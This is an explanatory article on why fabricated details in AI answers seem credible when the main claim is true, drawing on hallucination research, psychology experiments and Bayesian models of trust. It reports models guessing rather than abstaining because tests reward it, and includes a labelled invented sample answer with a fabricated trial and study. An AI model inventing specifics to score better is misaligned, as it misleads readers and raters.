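# How a correct gist lends false credibility to fabricated details in AI answers

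## What are the gist and the details of an AI answer?

A single answer from a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can contain a dozen separate claims. The main claim, or gist, can be true while some of the details are false. The false details are often specific, such as a date, a page number or a court case that never took place. AI researchers call this hallucination, which *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) defines as content that is fluent and grammatical but inaccurate or unsupported by outside evidence. A reader who recognises the gist as true may trust the invented details too. Whether readers do this, and why, matters to anyone who uses such answers and to the companies that train their models on people's ratings of them.

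### A constructed example

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether the usual tests of AI models reward guessing. The reply below is invented for illustration, but it discusses a real paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues.

Most tests give a model one point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model scores higher by guessing than by abstaining. Adam Kalai and three co-authors made this argument in a paper dated 4 September 2025. They had asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, and it gave three wrong dates. They also ran a trial with 212 students, who guessed twice as often when a blank scored nothing. Marlow and Teague had found the same effect in school exams in 2019.

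The trial with 212 students never took place, and Marlow and Teague's study does not exist. Everything else is true. Split into single statements, the answer looks like this:

| Statement | Part of the answer | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Most tests give no credit for "I don't know", so guessing raises a model's score | Gist | True |
| Adam Kalai and three co-authors made this argument | Detail | True |
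| Their paper bears the date 4 September 2025 | Detail | True |
| DeepSeek-V3 gave three wrong dates for Kalai's birthday | Detail | True |
| In a trial, 212 students guessed twice as often when a blank scored nothing | Detail | Fabricated |
| Marlow and Teague found the same effect in school exams in 2019 | Detail | Fabricated |

The gist of an answer is its main claim without the specifics. Someone who read only the first two sentences of the reply would still have a correct answer. A detail is a specific attached to the gist, such as a name, date, figure, quotation or source. A detail is fabricated if the model produced it without basis and it is false or refers to nothing real. Each row of the table is an atomic claim, a short statement you can check separately. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) describes FActScore, a method that scores a text by splitting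 it into atomic claims and checking each against a knowledge source.

The line between gist and details depends partly on the question. If the question had been when Kalai's paper came out, the date would be the gist. The number of atomic claims also depends on who splits the answer. The table has six, two of them false. But the row about the students contains three statements (there was a trial, it had 212 students, they guessed twice as often), and counting those separately makes four false claims out of eight. The share of false claims rises from one third to one half, although the answer is the same.

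A detail without basis can also turn out to be true. Alansari and Luqman give the example of a model that correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* but adds that she "completed the manuscript in 1797", which the reference text does not mention. They count the addition as a hallucination even though it may be correct. By the definition above, it would be a fabricated detail only if it were false. A model can also repeat an error from its training text, in which case the detail is false but the model did not make it up. A reader who has only the answer can't tell these cases apart.

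Readers' judgments are also used to train models. Companies show people two answers to the same question and record which one each person judged better, producing preference data. A reward model learns from these data to score answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer trains a language model to produce answers that score well with the reward model. If a rater doesn't notice that the 212 students were invented, the preference data contain no record of the error.

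### Why the details go wrong more often than the gist

Kalai and colleagues, at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, trace invented facts to both stages of a model's training. In the first stage, pretraining, the model fits a probability distribution to a very large body of text. It can learn anything that has a pattern, such as spelling, so models rarely misspell a word. But a person's birthday can't be inferred from their name or work, so the date needs to appear in the training text, preferably more than once.

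Their proof goes through a simpler task. Take a pile of statements, half of them valid and half random errors, and sort one half from the other. Any language model can do the sorting: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. Kalai and colleagues show that

$$\mathrm{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{sort}} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

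where err is the rate at which the model generates errors, err_sort is the share of statements that it sorts wrongly, |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures miscalibration, which they argue is small after pretraining. For birthdays that never appeared in the training text, the sorting is close to a coin toss, so err_sort is near one half. There are 364 wrong dates for every right one, so the ratio that follows is tiny. The bound therefore comes out near 1, and a model that produces a date at all will almost always produce a wrong one.

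A related result covers facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20 percent of birthdays appear only once, one should expect a model fresh from pretraining to hallucinate on at least 20 percent of all birthdays, even if the training text contains no mistakes.

The paper does not divide answers into gist and details, but it applies to them fairly directly. The main claim of a typical answer appears in many documents, in many wordings. A minor co-author's name appears in far fewer, and the page number of a particular sentence may appear in none. The gist is also easier to get right because it is vaguer. "Sometime in autumn" is correct if the event fell on any of about ninety dates, whereas "September 30" allows only one.

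In a small test in the same paper, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots in May 2025 for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, without letting them search the web. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", 2002. DeepSeek gave "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", Harvard, 2005, and Llama gave "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games", MIT, 2007. Each title would suit a machine learning researcher like Kalai, but none of the answers has the right title or the right year (2001).

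Gaps in the training text explain why a model lacks a detail, but not why it supplies one anyway instead of leaving it out. Kalai and colleagues explain this by the second stage of training, post-training, in which developers refine the model and measure their progress on standard tests. Most of these tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". Suppose a model's best guess at a date has a 10 percent chance of being right. Guessing earns 0.1 points on average and abstaining earns nothing, so a model that always guesses scores higher than an equally knowledgeable one that admits uncertainty, and a developer who optimises for the test ends up with a model that guesses.

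Results on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions that each ask only for a detail, fit this account. In an addendum to its GPT-5 system card (a developer's description of a model's tests and risks), OpenAI reported that the August 2025 version of GPT-5 answered 46 percent of the questions correctly and hallucinated on 49 percent. It declined to answer the remaining 5 percent or so.

Models can abstain far more often than this. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos Preview answered "unsure" to 55.2 percent of a set of multilingual factual questions and got only 12.1 percent wrong. But abstaining also reduces the number of correct answers. Anthropic found that a later model, Mythos 5.1, abstained less often than Mythos 5 on questions it had to answer from memory. It gave more correct answers and more incorrect ones, and its net score was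 slightly lower.

### Twelve details at 95 percent

A small error rate per detail adds up over a long answer. Say that an answer contains 12 details, that each is right with probability 0.95, and that the errors are independent of each other. The probability that all 12 are right is

$$0.95^{12} \approx 0.54$$

A model that gets 95 percent of details right can still make at least one error in 46 percent of answers that contain 12 details. For 95 percent of these answers to be free of error, accuracy per detail would have to rise to about 99.6 percent, or one mistake in roughly 235 details. Spot checks don't help much. If one of the 12 details is wrong, a reader who looks up one at random will find the error one time in twelve.

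The independence assumption is surely too simple. A model that knows little about an obscure chemist will probably get the birthplace, employer and prize all wrong in the same answer. If errors cluster like this, more of the other answers will be free of them. Figures for an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.2 Thinking, give some idea of the size of the effect. Aigazine, reporting on the GPT-5.2 system card, says that 0.8 percent of the model's claims were wrong and 5.8 percent of its answers had at least one major error. The rate per answer was about seven times the rate per claim. If errors were independent, answers of only about seven claims would produce the 5.8 percent figure. Many chatbot answers contain more claims than that, which suggests some clustering, although counting only major errors would also lower the figure.

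### Error rates in late 2026

AI answers have no single current error rate, because developers and researchers test different things and count in different units. In September 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 Astra*, the model's launch page, that the model scored 4.2 percent on an internal hallucination benchmark, compared with 12.2 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement if the score measures what it appears to measure. However, Forlini (2026) found in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, a report for Fortune, that the company briefly changed the 4.2 to 2 percent on launch day and then changed it back. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Fortune that OpenAI had published "barely any details about the evaluation" and had left out even the number of test items.

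OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one factuality test. The test uses conversations in which ChatGPT users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model, and an answer fails if it contains any error. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI chose these conversations because they are likely to prompt hallucinations, and it says error rates in everyday use should be much lower.

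Independent measurements are less favourable. The company Vectara runs a leaderboard that tests how accurately models summarise a supplied document, without having to recall facts. Even on this task, according to *GauntletScore* (2026), the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had hallucination rates between 6.5 and 19.2 percent on 22 October 2026.

Software packages, the bundles of code that programmers install by name, allow an unusually clear test of one type of detail because a package either exists or it doesn't. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested five models with about 40,000 requests each. Between 3.6 and 5.0 percent of the packages they mentioned didn't exist. The best of the five, Claude Haiku 4.5, did about as well as the best model in a 2024 study. None of the five is among the strongest models of late 2026, so the result shows slow progress among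 mid-sized and older models but doesn't show how the strongest would do.

On some subjects, errors have nearly disappeared. *Japanese Stroke LLM Evaluation* (2026) found no hallucinations in the stroke-care answers of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 in June 2026, whereas OpenAI's older o3 had produced nine the previous October. Good models may still be more likely than weak ones to give partly false answers, because they write more. In *HalluScore* (2026), a test in Arabic, such answers were rare overall but more common from Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet than from GPT-5 and o3. The two Claude models made few outright factual errors, but they wrote more than 20 words per answer, while GPT-5 and o3 wrote fewer than ten.

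An invented detail in a late-2026 answer therefore tends to appear among mostly correct statements, so readers' trust in the true parts could spread to the false ones.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

People do accept invented details, sometimes with serious consequences. *GauntletScore* cites a public database, kept by Damien Charlotin, that listed 2,292 court cases with AI-fabricated or suspect content by November 2026. In one of them, a California appeals court sanctioned an attorney $5,000 for citing a case that does not exist. The database doesn't show what made the citations look credible. The lawyers may have recognised the legal point as correct and assumed that the case behind it was real. The case name and number may have made a doubtful legal point look well researched. Or the text may have read like a competent brief, so nobody examined the individual sentences.

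These are different effects, and each needs its own experiment. The sample answer can serve for all of them.

To test whether a true gist makes the details credible, researchers can show some readers the answer as it stands and others a version that attaches the same two invented details to a main claim they can see is false. They then ask both groups whether the trial with 212 students took place. If the first group believes in the trial more, the gist has lent that detail credibility. This is the effect that matters for fabricated details in otherwise correct answers.

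To test whether details make the gist credible, one group reads the gist alone and the other reads it with all five details, then both groups report whether they believe that tests reward guessing. If the details increased belief, that would be worrying where the gist is false, but where it is true they would only have persuaded people of something correct. The experiment doesn't measure whether people also believed the details.

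*Does style make everything credible?* Here the claims stay the same while the wording changes, for example from halting and hedged to smooth and confident. If readers then believe both the gist and the details more, the smooth wording caused the increase, and it would work just as well for an answer that was entirely wrong.

All of these can operate at once in an ordinary chatbot answer, since the gist is usually right, the details are plentiful and the prose is smooth. A survey that finds high trust in AI answers is compatible with any of them. Only a study that varies whether the gist is true, while keeping the details and wording fixed, can show that the gist causes the trust.

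## Does a true claim make a false one beside it more believable?

The experiments closest to this design are about disinformation. Professional deceivers have long recommended mixing lies with facts. Ion Pacepa, a Romanian intelligence officer during the Cold War, wrote that a disinformation story needs a "kernel of truth" to be credible. A language model produces the same mixture by accident when it attaches invented details to a correct main claim, so it matters whether mixing in facts does make false claims more believable.

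### An accurate claim next to an implausible one

*Dressing-up disinformation* (2026), a preprint by Ákos Szegőfi, Oana Stanciu and Christophe Heintz, describes three experiments on whether accurate claims make an implausible one beside them more believable. Szegőfi's doctoral thesis, *Gaming epistemic vigilance* (2025), gives the full methods and results. The researchers call the implausible claim the target and the accurate claims around it the dressing. The dressing has to be about the same topic as the target, but it doesn't have to support it.

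Here is an invented example: "An octopus has three hearts. Most octopuses live for more than thirty years." Only the first sentence is true, and the number of hearts is no evidence of how long the animal lives. If people still find the false claim more believable when they read it next to the true one, that is the dressing-up effect.

The researchers wrote twelve short scenarios about art, health, biology and history, and avoided politics, where readers already have strong opinions. They had 140 people rate the claims from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 6 (completely accurate), then kept the six scenarios in which the dressing averaged above 4.5 and the target below 3. So readers in these experiments mostly recognised the dressing as true and doubted the target.

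In the main experiment, which had 303 participants, people read a whole scenario and then saw it again with the target underlined. They rated only the underlined claim. For comparison, some targets appeared next to another implausible claim instead of an accurate one, in a text of the same length. A further experiment, with 78 people, turned the scenarios into conversations in which one source made the accurate claim and another made the target claim. These are the average ratings of the target:

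| What accompanied the target | Who said it | Average rating of the target |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 2.69 |
| Accurate claim, before the target | Same source | 3.33 |
| Accurate claim, after the target | Same source | 3.34 |
| Implausible claim | Same source | 2.57 |
| Accurate claim | Different source | 2.41 |
| Implausible claim | Different source | 2.39 |

An accurate companion claim raised the target claim's rating by 0.64 points, about four tenths of a standard deviation. The average rating was still below the scale's midpoint of 3.5, so the average reader still thought the target was more likely wrong than right.

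The comparison between accurate and implausible companions is firmer than the comparison with the target alone, because the same people rated targets with both kinds of companion, while a separate group rated the targets on their own, according to the thesis's supplementary materials. Some psychologists think that readers take a long message as a sign of expertise, whatever it says. That can't explain why the accurate companion raised the rating, because the implausible one would then have raised it too, and it didn't.

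The position of the accurate claim made no difference. Szegőfi calculated that the data were nearly eight times as likely if order had no effect as they were if it had one.

To show that the effect disappeared with two sources, the researchers compared this experiment's ratings with those that different people gave in the main experiment, which weakens the result. A conversation between two sources might also suggest a disagreement, which could make readers more suspicious of the second speaker. A comparison within the two-source experiment is cleaner. The same 78 people rated the target almost the same whether the other source's claim was accurate (2.41) or implausible (2.39).

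Participants may just have been careless, since they were doing small paid tasks online and had little reason to think hard about the topics. To test this, the researchers gave 296 new participants 10 pence per scenario and let them bet any part of it on the target being true. A correct bet tripled the stake. A limit of 35 seconds per scenario left no time to look up the answer. Participants bet on 64.5 percent of the targets that stood alone and on 70.1 percent of those shown with an accurate companion claim.

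The generous terms may explain why people bet on so many implausible claims. If someone thinks a claim is true with probability *p*, a stake of one penny returns 3*p* pence on average, so betting pays whenever *p* is above one third. A bet therefore shows only that someone thought the claim had some chance of being true, not that they believed it. For the same reason, the difference of 5.6 percentage points can't be converted into points on the six-point scale. The experiment shows that paying people for accuracy doesn't eliminate the effect, but it can't show whether paying them reduces it.

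### Why the opposite claim gained too

The most informative result from the main experiment looks paradoxical, because the same accurate claim raised belief in both the target and its opposite. Belief in the opposite, which in the octopus example would be "Most octopuses live for less than thirty years," rose by about 0.83 points.

Readers weren't treating the added detail as a reason to believe the claim beside it. If they had taken having three hearts as evidence for a long life, they would also have taken it as evidence against a short one, and their rating of the opposite claim would have fallen.

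The readers' judgments are also consistent, because the two groups had different information. Both groups read a source with the same correct facts about octopuses, but one source said that octopuses live long and the other said that they don't. Each group gave its source a bit more credit than it would have given a stranger who made only that claim.

This, together with the experiment with two sources, suggests that an accurate claim makes the source look better informed, and that readers then give more credit to whatever else it says. The researchers show with simulations that even a reader who updates beliefs by the rules of probability would do this. But they never asked participants how knowledgeable or honest the source seemed, so they can only infer that those judgments caused the effect. Another explanation fits the ratings about as well: people may simply form a good impression of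 a speaker and extend it to everything the speaker says, without reasoning about competence.

On both accounts, the extra credibility does not depend on what the false claim says. In the sample answer about tests that reward guessing, a correct gist would add as much credibility to a trial with 212 students as to one with 40, or to one that found the reverse. A reader's increased confidence in such a detail would not indicate whether it is right.

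### When order matters

*The Half-Truth Effect and Its Implications for Sustainability* (2022), an earlier study from the University of Cincinnati, seems to contradict part of this. It found that a true claim makes a false one more believable only if the true claim comes first.

The researchers first asked 383 students to rate 61 statements about sustainability and genetically modified organisms (GMOs). They chose statements that people correctly recognised as true or false, and on which liberals and conservatives agreed. Then they joined pairs of statements with the word "therefore" to make social media posts. One post began with the true premise that sustainable practices may be costly for businesses and ended with the false conclusion "therefore sustainability is about choosing the environment over people". Another had the same two statements in reverse order. Other posts had two true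 statements or two false ones.

In the first experiment, 287 people each read one post about sustainability and rated how truthful and how honest it was. A post that began with a true statement got higher ratings than one that began with a false statement. The truth of the second statement made no significant difference, so a true statement followed by a false one was rated about as highly as two true statements. When people later saw the post with a counterargument printed on it, ratings fell for all four combinations of true and false statements, but the gap between true and false openings remained.

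So order made no difference in one set of experiments and determined the result in the other. Both sets used unrelated claims on a shared topic and recruited participants mainly through Amazon's online marketplace Mechanical Turk. But their materials differed in at least three ways that could explain the conflict.

Szegőfi's participants rated the target claim by itself, while participants in the half-truth study rated the whole post. The half-truth study's abstract describes the effect as greater belief in a false claim, but the researchers never asked about that claim separately. Participants who judged only the premise and ignored the rest would produce the observed pattern without necessarily believing the false conclusion.

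Because the word "therefore" joined the statements, swapping their order made the false statement a conclusion in one version and a premise in the other. People have good reason to be stricter about premises, since a false premise can't support a conclusion. Szegőfi's scenarios did not present the target as following from the dressing, so changing the order did not change their roles in an argument.

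Szegőfi's participants had seen the entire scenario twice before they gave a rating, so they knew the accurate claim wherever it appeared. But the readers of the posts gave their first rating after a single reading, when the first impression may have counted for more.

Neither study varied these features one at a time, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The rating question looks like the most important one. If it explains the conflict, the half-truth study provides little evidence about belief in invented details and more about how people grade a mixed text. That would still be relevant to people who rate AI answers, because they often give a whole answer a single score.

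The second experiment, with 425 people and posts about GMOs, also measured "bullshit receptivity", which is how profound people find grammatical but meaningless sentences such as "Hidden meaning transforms unparalleled abstract beauty". Only people with low scores, who were least impressed by such sentences, showed the half-truth effect. People with moderate and high scores rated all four kinds of post about equally truthful.

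The researchers suggest that a premise's truth can influence you only if you check it. In their account, people who check and find it true relax their scrutiny, while people who don't check accept claims to a similar degree whether or not the premise is true. This fits reasonably well with the idea that a true claim makes a false one more believable by changing how readers judge the source. It's also a little discouraging, since reading critically doesn't necessarily protect you. But *The Half-Truth Effect and Its Implications for Sustainability* did not measure any of the proposed intermediate steps, such as trust in the post's author or a general readiness to agree.

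Chatbots often put the main claim first and the specifics after it, as in the sample answer. If order does matter, this is the order that would make the invented details more believable.

### Is a familiar topic enough?

A simpler possible explanation is that people accept a false detail in a true answer because recognising the topic makes the detail feel right. On this view, a familiar topic would have this effect whatever the source, and whether or not the gist is true.

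Begg, Armour and Kerr (1985), in *On Believing What We Remember*, found some support for this. People rated new details about familiar topics as truer than new details about unfamiliar ones. McLennan (2023), in *How do people assess the truth of partially-familiar claims*, a University of Waikato thesis, tested a closely related idea in three experiments and found no such effect.

Participants first read 40 trivia claims, for example that the Nile flows northwards, and rated how interesting each one was. Later they judged 40 claims as true or false. Ten were exact repeats, ten were entirely new, and twenty combined a familiar part with a new one, such as the claim that the Nile is the longest river in Asia. McLennan had removed claims that nearly everyone believed or nearly everyone rejected, so that people would rely more on familiarity than on knowledge.

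In the first experiment, with a ten-minute break, 292 people called exact repeats true 25 percentage points more often than new claims. They called half-familiar claims true slightly less often than new ones, and it made little difference whether the familiar part was the subject of the sentence or the rest of it.

McLennan considered two ways the experiment could have hidden an effect. One was that after ten minutes, people might still remember the original sentence about the Nile, notice that the new one was different, and reject it for that reason. So in the second experiment, 208 people waited about 66 hours between the two lists. They still judged exact repeats true more often than new claims, now by 15 points, but the half-familiar claims still had no significant advantage.

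The other possibility was that a half-familiar claim feels easy only in comparison with something harder. To test this, the third experiment showed another 208 people the half-familiar claims mixed either with repeats only or with new claims only. Again there was no difference. The uncertainty is about six percentage points in either direction, so the result doesn't exclude a small effect. The increase in Szegőfi's betting experiment was about that size. But the three experiments together show no sign of a consistent increase.

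McLennan's thesis doesn't settle this disagreement with the 1985 finding. One possible reason for it is that 50 percent of the claims in McLennan's second list were half-familiar. Familiar items stand out more when they are rare, so a list with only a few of them might have given a different result. McLennan proposes testing this by varying the share of half-familiar claims from 10 to 90 percent.

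The thesis does not contradict the dressing-up effect, although it calls the familiar part a possible "kernel of truth". Half of the trivia claims were false, and nobody told participants which, so reading that the Nile flows northwards only brought the Nile to mind, without showing them that the source was right about something. If the dressing-up effect depends on a source gaining credibility, little in these experiments could have produced it. Together, the two sets of results suggest that recognising a subject does little by itself to make a false claim more believable, and that the effect requires a statement from the same source that the reader accepts as true.

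### Does a false detail pull down the rest?

Conversely, a reader who notices one obvious mistake might stop trusting the whole text. Szegőfi's results weakly suggest that this happens less than one would hope, since an implausible companion claim did not significantly lower the target's rating. However, readers already doubted the targets, so their ratings had less room to fall.

In *Are People Easily Duped by Disinformation?*, Ding and Ge (2023) tested the question with materials that look more like an AI answer, using news items in which they changed only a single detail. Their 843 participants in China first read a vague version of one of three items and rated its credibility from 1 to 6. Then half read the item with a true detail filled in, half read it with a false one, and everyone rated it again.

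| Detail filled in | True version | Credibility before and after | False version | Credibility before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What can change a person's blood type | Blood stem cell transplant | 2.83 → 3.92 | Heart transplant | 2.65 → 2.69 |
| The element that hair and diamonds share | Carbon | 2.77 → 3.50 | Nitrogen | 2.60 → 2.55 |
| Where pupils go to school in extreme cold | A village in Siberia | 2.99 → 4.22 | An invented town in France | 2.98 → 3.04 |

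A true detail raised the credibility of the item by 0.7 to 1.2 points, while a false one did not change it. Ding and Ge take this as support for the psychologist Hugo Mercier's theory that people are sceptical of new information by default and look more for reasons to accept it than for reasons to reject it. On this theory, a false detail gives people no reason to accept the item, but doesn't make it less credible.

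There is another possible explanation, though. No group read the vague version twice, so the effect of a second reading alone is unknown. It may raise ratings. In a separate study of 370 people, Ding and Ge found that those who read news items aloud or answered questions about them rated the items as more credible than those who just read them. Their ratings for four items totalled about 17 out of a possible 24, compared with 14.3. The difference was clear for one of the two false stories and narrowly missed significance for the other. If a second reading alone makes a story more credible, then the false detail did lower the rating, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

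Ding and Ge also looked separately at the 621 participants who had not heard of the story before and had not used a search engine. In this group, even false details raised credibility by 0.23 to 0.35 points, although the increase for the item about hair fell just short of significance. They speculate that people who can't check a detail take its presence as a sign that the story is sound.

That may be part of it, and a second reading could again account for some of the increase. But a true detail raised these people's ratings three to four times as much as a false one, so they did notice the difference. You can be new to a story about diamonds made of hair and still know that diamonds are carbon, or that France doesn't have Siberian winters. The details that language models invent are usually harder to catch. The wrong dissertation titles that chatbots gave for Adam Kalai, for example, were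 all plausible. To a reader who can't check it, such a detail may look much more like the true versions in the table than the false ones.

Two features of the experiment limit what we can conclude from it about invented details. Ding and Ge excluded 171 of the 1,036 people they had recruited because they couldn't identify what had changed between the two versions. The results therefore describe readers who noticed the detail, and many readers of a long answer won't. Participants also rated the news item as a whole, and nobody asked them whether they now believed that hair contains the same nitrogen as a diamond. The study therefore measures how a detail affects the credibility of the story around it, but doesn't test whether the story makes the detail more believable.

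### From paired claims to AI answers

An AI answer meets the main condition for the dressing-up effect because the reader gets all its claims from one source. Its invented claims also share a topic with its true ones, which usually outnumber those in Szegőfi's scenarios. The most recent abstract of *Dressing-up disinformation* concludes that readers need more independent information about how trustworthy a source is. A chatbot's overall reputation would not be enough, because the same model can be reliable on main claims but unreliable on page numbers.

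These experiments differ from AI answers in several ways, so it is hard to estimate the size of the effect in AI answers from them. Szegőfi chose claims that people disbelieved, and putting an accurate claim beside them raised their rating from 2.69 to 3.33. A plausible invention, such as a co-author with an ordinary name, would start from a higher rating, and these experiments didn't measure how much an accurate claim would raise it.

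The readers in the dressing-up experiments also already believed the accurate claim. People who ask a chatbot a question often don't know the answer. If they can't tell that the gist is right, they have no reason to take it as a sign that the source is well informed. The effect should be strongest in people who know enough to recognise that the main claim is right but not enough to check the details.

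When the sample answer attributes a finding to Marlow and Teague, a reader might take either the chatbot or the two invented researchers as the source. The dressing-up effect disappeared in experiments where a second speaker in a conversation made the false claim, but it is not known whether it also disappears when one source attributes the claim to another.

AI answers differ most from the study materials in how the text is structured. Szegőfi's scenarios and the posts in the half-truth study consist of separate claims that a reader can accept or reject one by one. In an AI answer, the detail is often inside the sentence that states the gist, as in "As a trial with 212 students showed, people guess more when a blank scores nothing." To doubt the trial, readers have to question part of a sentence whose main point they agree with. In Szegőfi's study, the researchers underlined the claim participants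 were supposed to judge. Someone reading a chatbot's answer doesn't have that help and may accept the whole sentence without considering whether the trial took place.

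## When is it reasonable to trust details because the gist is right?

Szegőfi's participants gave an implausible claim more credit when the same source had said something accurate. This can be reasonable. If a stranger in a museum correctly tells you who painted a picture, you have some reason to believe them about the year too, because people who know painters tend to know dates. The same reasoning works for a chatbot only if its details are right more often when its gist is right than when its gist is wrong.

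### How one claim becomes evidence for the next

Philosophers and psychologists model this inference with Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) compares two of these models, one by Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann and one by Erik Olsson.

Bovens and Hartmann assume that a source is one of two kinds. A reliable source always reports the truth. An unreliable source answers at random, as if by tossing a coin. The listener doesn't know which kind is speaking. Let *r* be the probability that the listener gives to the source being reliable, and *h* the probability that the listener gives to a claim before hearing it. Once the source asserts the claim, the probability that the source is reliable becomes

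$$r' = \frac{h\,r}{h\,r + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-r)}$$

Suppose *r*, the listener's probability that the source is reliable, is 0.5. If the source makes a claim that the listener already thought 90 percent likely, *r* rises to 0.64. If the listener thought the claim only 10 percent likely, *r* falls to 0.17, but the listener's belief in the claim still rises to 25 percent because the source may be reliable. The listener then uses the new value of *r* to judge the source's next claim, so a true gist can make a detail more credible.

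Olsson's model replaces the two kinds of source with a continuous scale. The scale runs from sources that are always right, through sources that answer at random, to sources that are always wrong, whose claims are evidence for the opposite.

In both models, listeners judge a source by their own beliefs because they have no independent record of how often it was right. This is a serious weakness, since a chatbot will gain trust by repeating a reader's misconception and lose trust by correcting it. Merdes and colleagues conclude from their simulations that neither model solves the basic problem of learning whom to trust from testimony alone.

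### Do people revise their trust this way?

In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) asked participants how reliable a source seemed, which Szegőfi did not. In one experiment, 131 people rated a speaker's reliability from 0 to 10 before and after reading a claim by that speaker. Some claims were expected, such as that drinking plenty is good for a severe cough, and others were unexpected, such as that valium is good for one. Ratings rose by 0.45 points after expected claims and fell by 1.12 after unexpected ones. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 79 people, the rise was similar (0.51), but the fall was small and inconclusive.

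Another experiment, with 416 people, did not mention reliability. Participants imagined hearing Michael, a nurse, recommend a cough remedy to someone else. He then told the participants that a new medicine called Fluentem can prevent heart attacks and strokes. They found the Fluentem claim more convincing, by 0.64 points out of 10, when the cough remedy was the one they expected. So they did carry their impression of the first claim over to the second.

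But almost none of the difference came from the expected claim making Michael more credible. A third group, who read only the claim about Fluentem, gave ratings 0.09 points below those of people who had first read an expected claim, a gap indistinguishable from zero. The unexpected claim lowered ratings by 0.56 points, although this was not conclusive by the researchers' own criterion either.

In Szegőfi's experiments, the accurate companion claim made the difference. Differences in the materials may explain this. The claim about Fluentem was neutral, so its rating had more room to fall than the ratings of Szegőfi's implausible claims. Participants also knew that Michael was a nurse, and sensible advice about coughs adds little to the credibility that gives him.

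### A worked example

Suppose a source has an even chance of being reliable or unreliable, and that the two kinds perform like this:

| Kind of source | Gets the gist right | Gets a detail right |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 95% | 90% |
| Unreliable | 50% | 20% |

These figures are illustrative. Suppose also that, within each kind of source, getting the gist right doesn't affect the chance of getting a detail right. Before the reader knows anything about the answer, a given detail has a 0.55 probability of being right, the average of 0.9 and 0.2.

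Now the reader sees that the gist is right. Reliable sources produce a correct gist more often, so the probability that this source is reliable rises:

$$P(\text{reliable} \mid \text{gist right}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.95}{0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.5} \approx 0.655$$

The probability that the detail is right becomes

$$0.655 \times 0.9 + 0.345 \times 0.2 \approx 0.66$$

So the correct gist justifies raising confidence in a detail from 0.55 to 0.66. It is reasonable to trust the details a little more, but not to take them for granted, since about a third are still wrong.

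A language model may be both kinds of source, depending on the topic. On a well-covered topic, it gets both the gist and the details right. On a thinly covered one, it may still get the gist right but invent the details. If it gets the gist right 95 percent of the time on both kinds of topic, a correct gist doesn't show which kind this is, and the probability that the detail is right stays at 0.55. If gist accuracy on thinly covered topics were 90 percent instead, that probability would rise only to 0.56.

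Here is what different pieces of knowledge would do to the probability that a given detail is right:

| What the reader knows | Gist accuracy 95% or 50% | Gist accuracy 95% on both |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| The gist is right | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| The gist is wrong | 0.26 | 0.55 |
| Another detail is right | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Another detail is wrong | 0.28 | 0.28 |

In the first column, a wrong gist lowers the probability far more than a correct one raises it. Most sources get the gist right, so a correct gist carries little information. Collins and colleagues found the same asymmetry in their experiment about Fluentem.

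In both columns, a second detail is more informative than the gist, except when either is wrong, where the difference is small. Looking up one of an answer's dates is a better way to judge whether its other dates are right than recognising its main claim.

### How closely do gist and details go together in real models?

The example depends on figures that nobody seems to have measured directly for the strongest models. But there is a limit that holds whatever they are. The probability that a detail is right, given a correct gist, can't exceed the overall probability that details are right divided by the overall probability that the gist is right:

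$$P(\text{detail right} \mid \text{gist right}) \leq \frac{P(\text{detail right})}{P(\text{gist right})}$$

If a model gets 95 percent of its gists and 55 percent of its details right, a correct gist can raise the probability that a detail is right from 0.55 to at most 0.58, even if every correct detail appears in an answer with a correct gist. So the better a model becomes at main claims, the less readers can infer about the details from a correct main claim. This is a problem because such a model also gives readers the most correct gists, which can make its details seem credible.

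Some studies of smaller models come close to measuring the relationship between a correct gist and correct details. Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, asked four models with downloadable weights when and where well-known people were born and died. They scored the dates as given, then again after making them less precise. The last column below follows from their figures.

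| Model | Vaguer form | Date right as given | Vaguer form right | Date right as given, if the vaguer form is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | Year | 61% | 84% | 73% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Year | 50% | 83% | 60% |
| Ministral 3 3B | Year | 38% | 75% | 51% |
| LFM2.5-1.2B | Century | 14% | 87% | 16% |

A reader who recognised that Ministral had the year right could reasonably raise their estimate that the full date was correct from 38 to 51 percent. Recognising that LFM had the century right would tell them almost nothing about the full date, because LFM usually gets the century right whether or not the full date is correct.

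Even the increase for Ministral is partly automatic, since a date can't be right if its year is wrong. The sample answer about tests that reward guessing has no such link, because its gist is true whether or not anyone ran a trial with 212 students. The increase could well be smaller for details of that kind.

Larger models also become less accurate as their answers become more specific. *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.5-flash classified species in photographs less accurately as the categories got finer.

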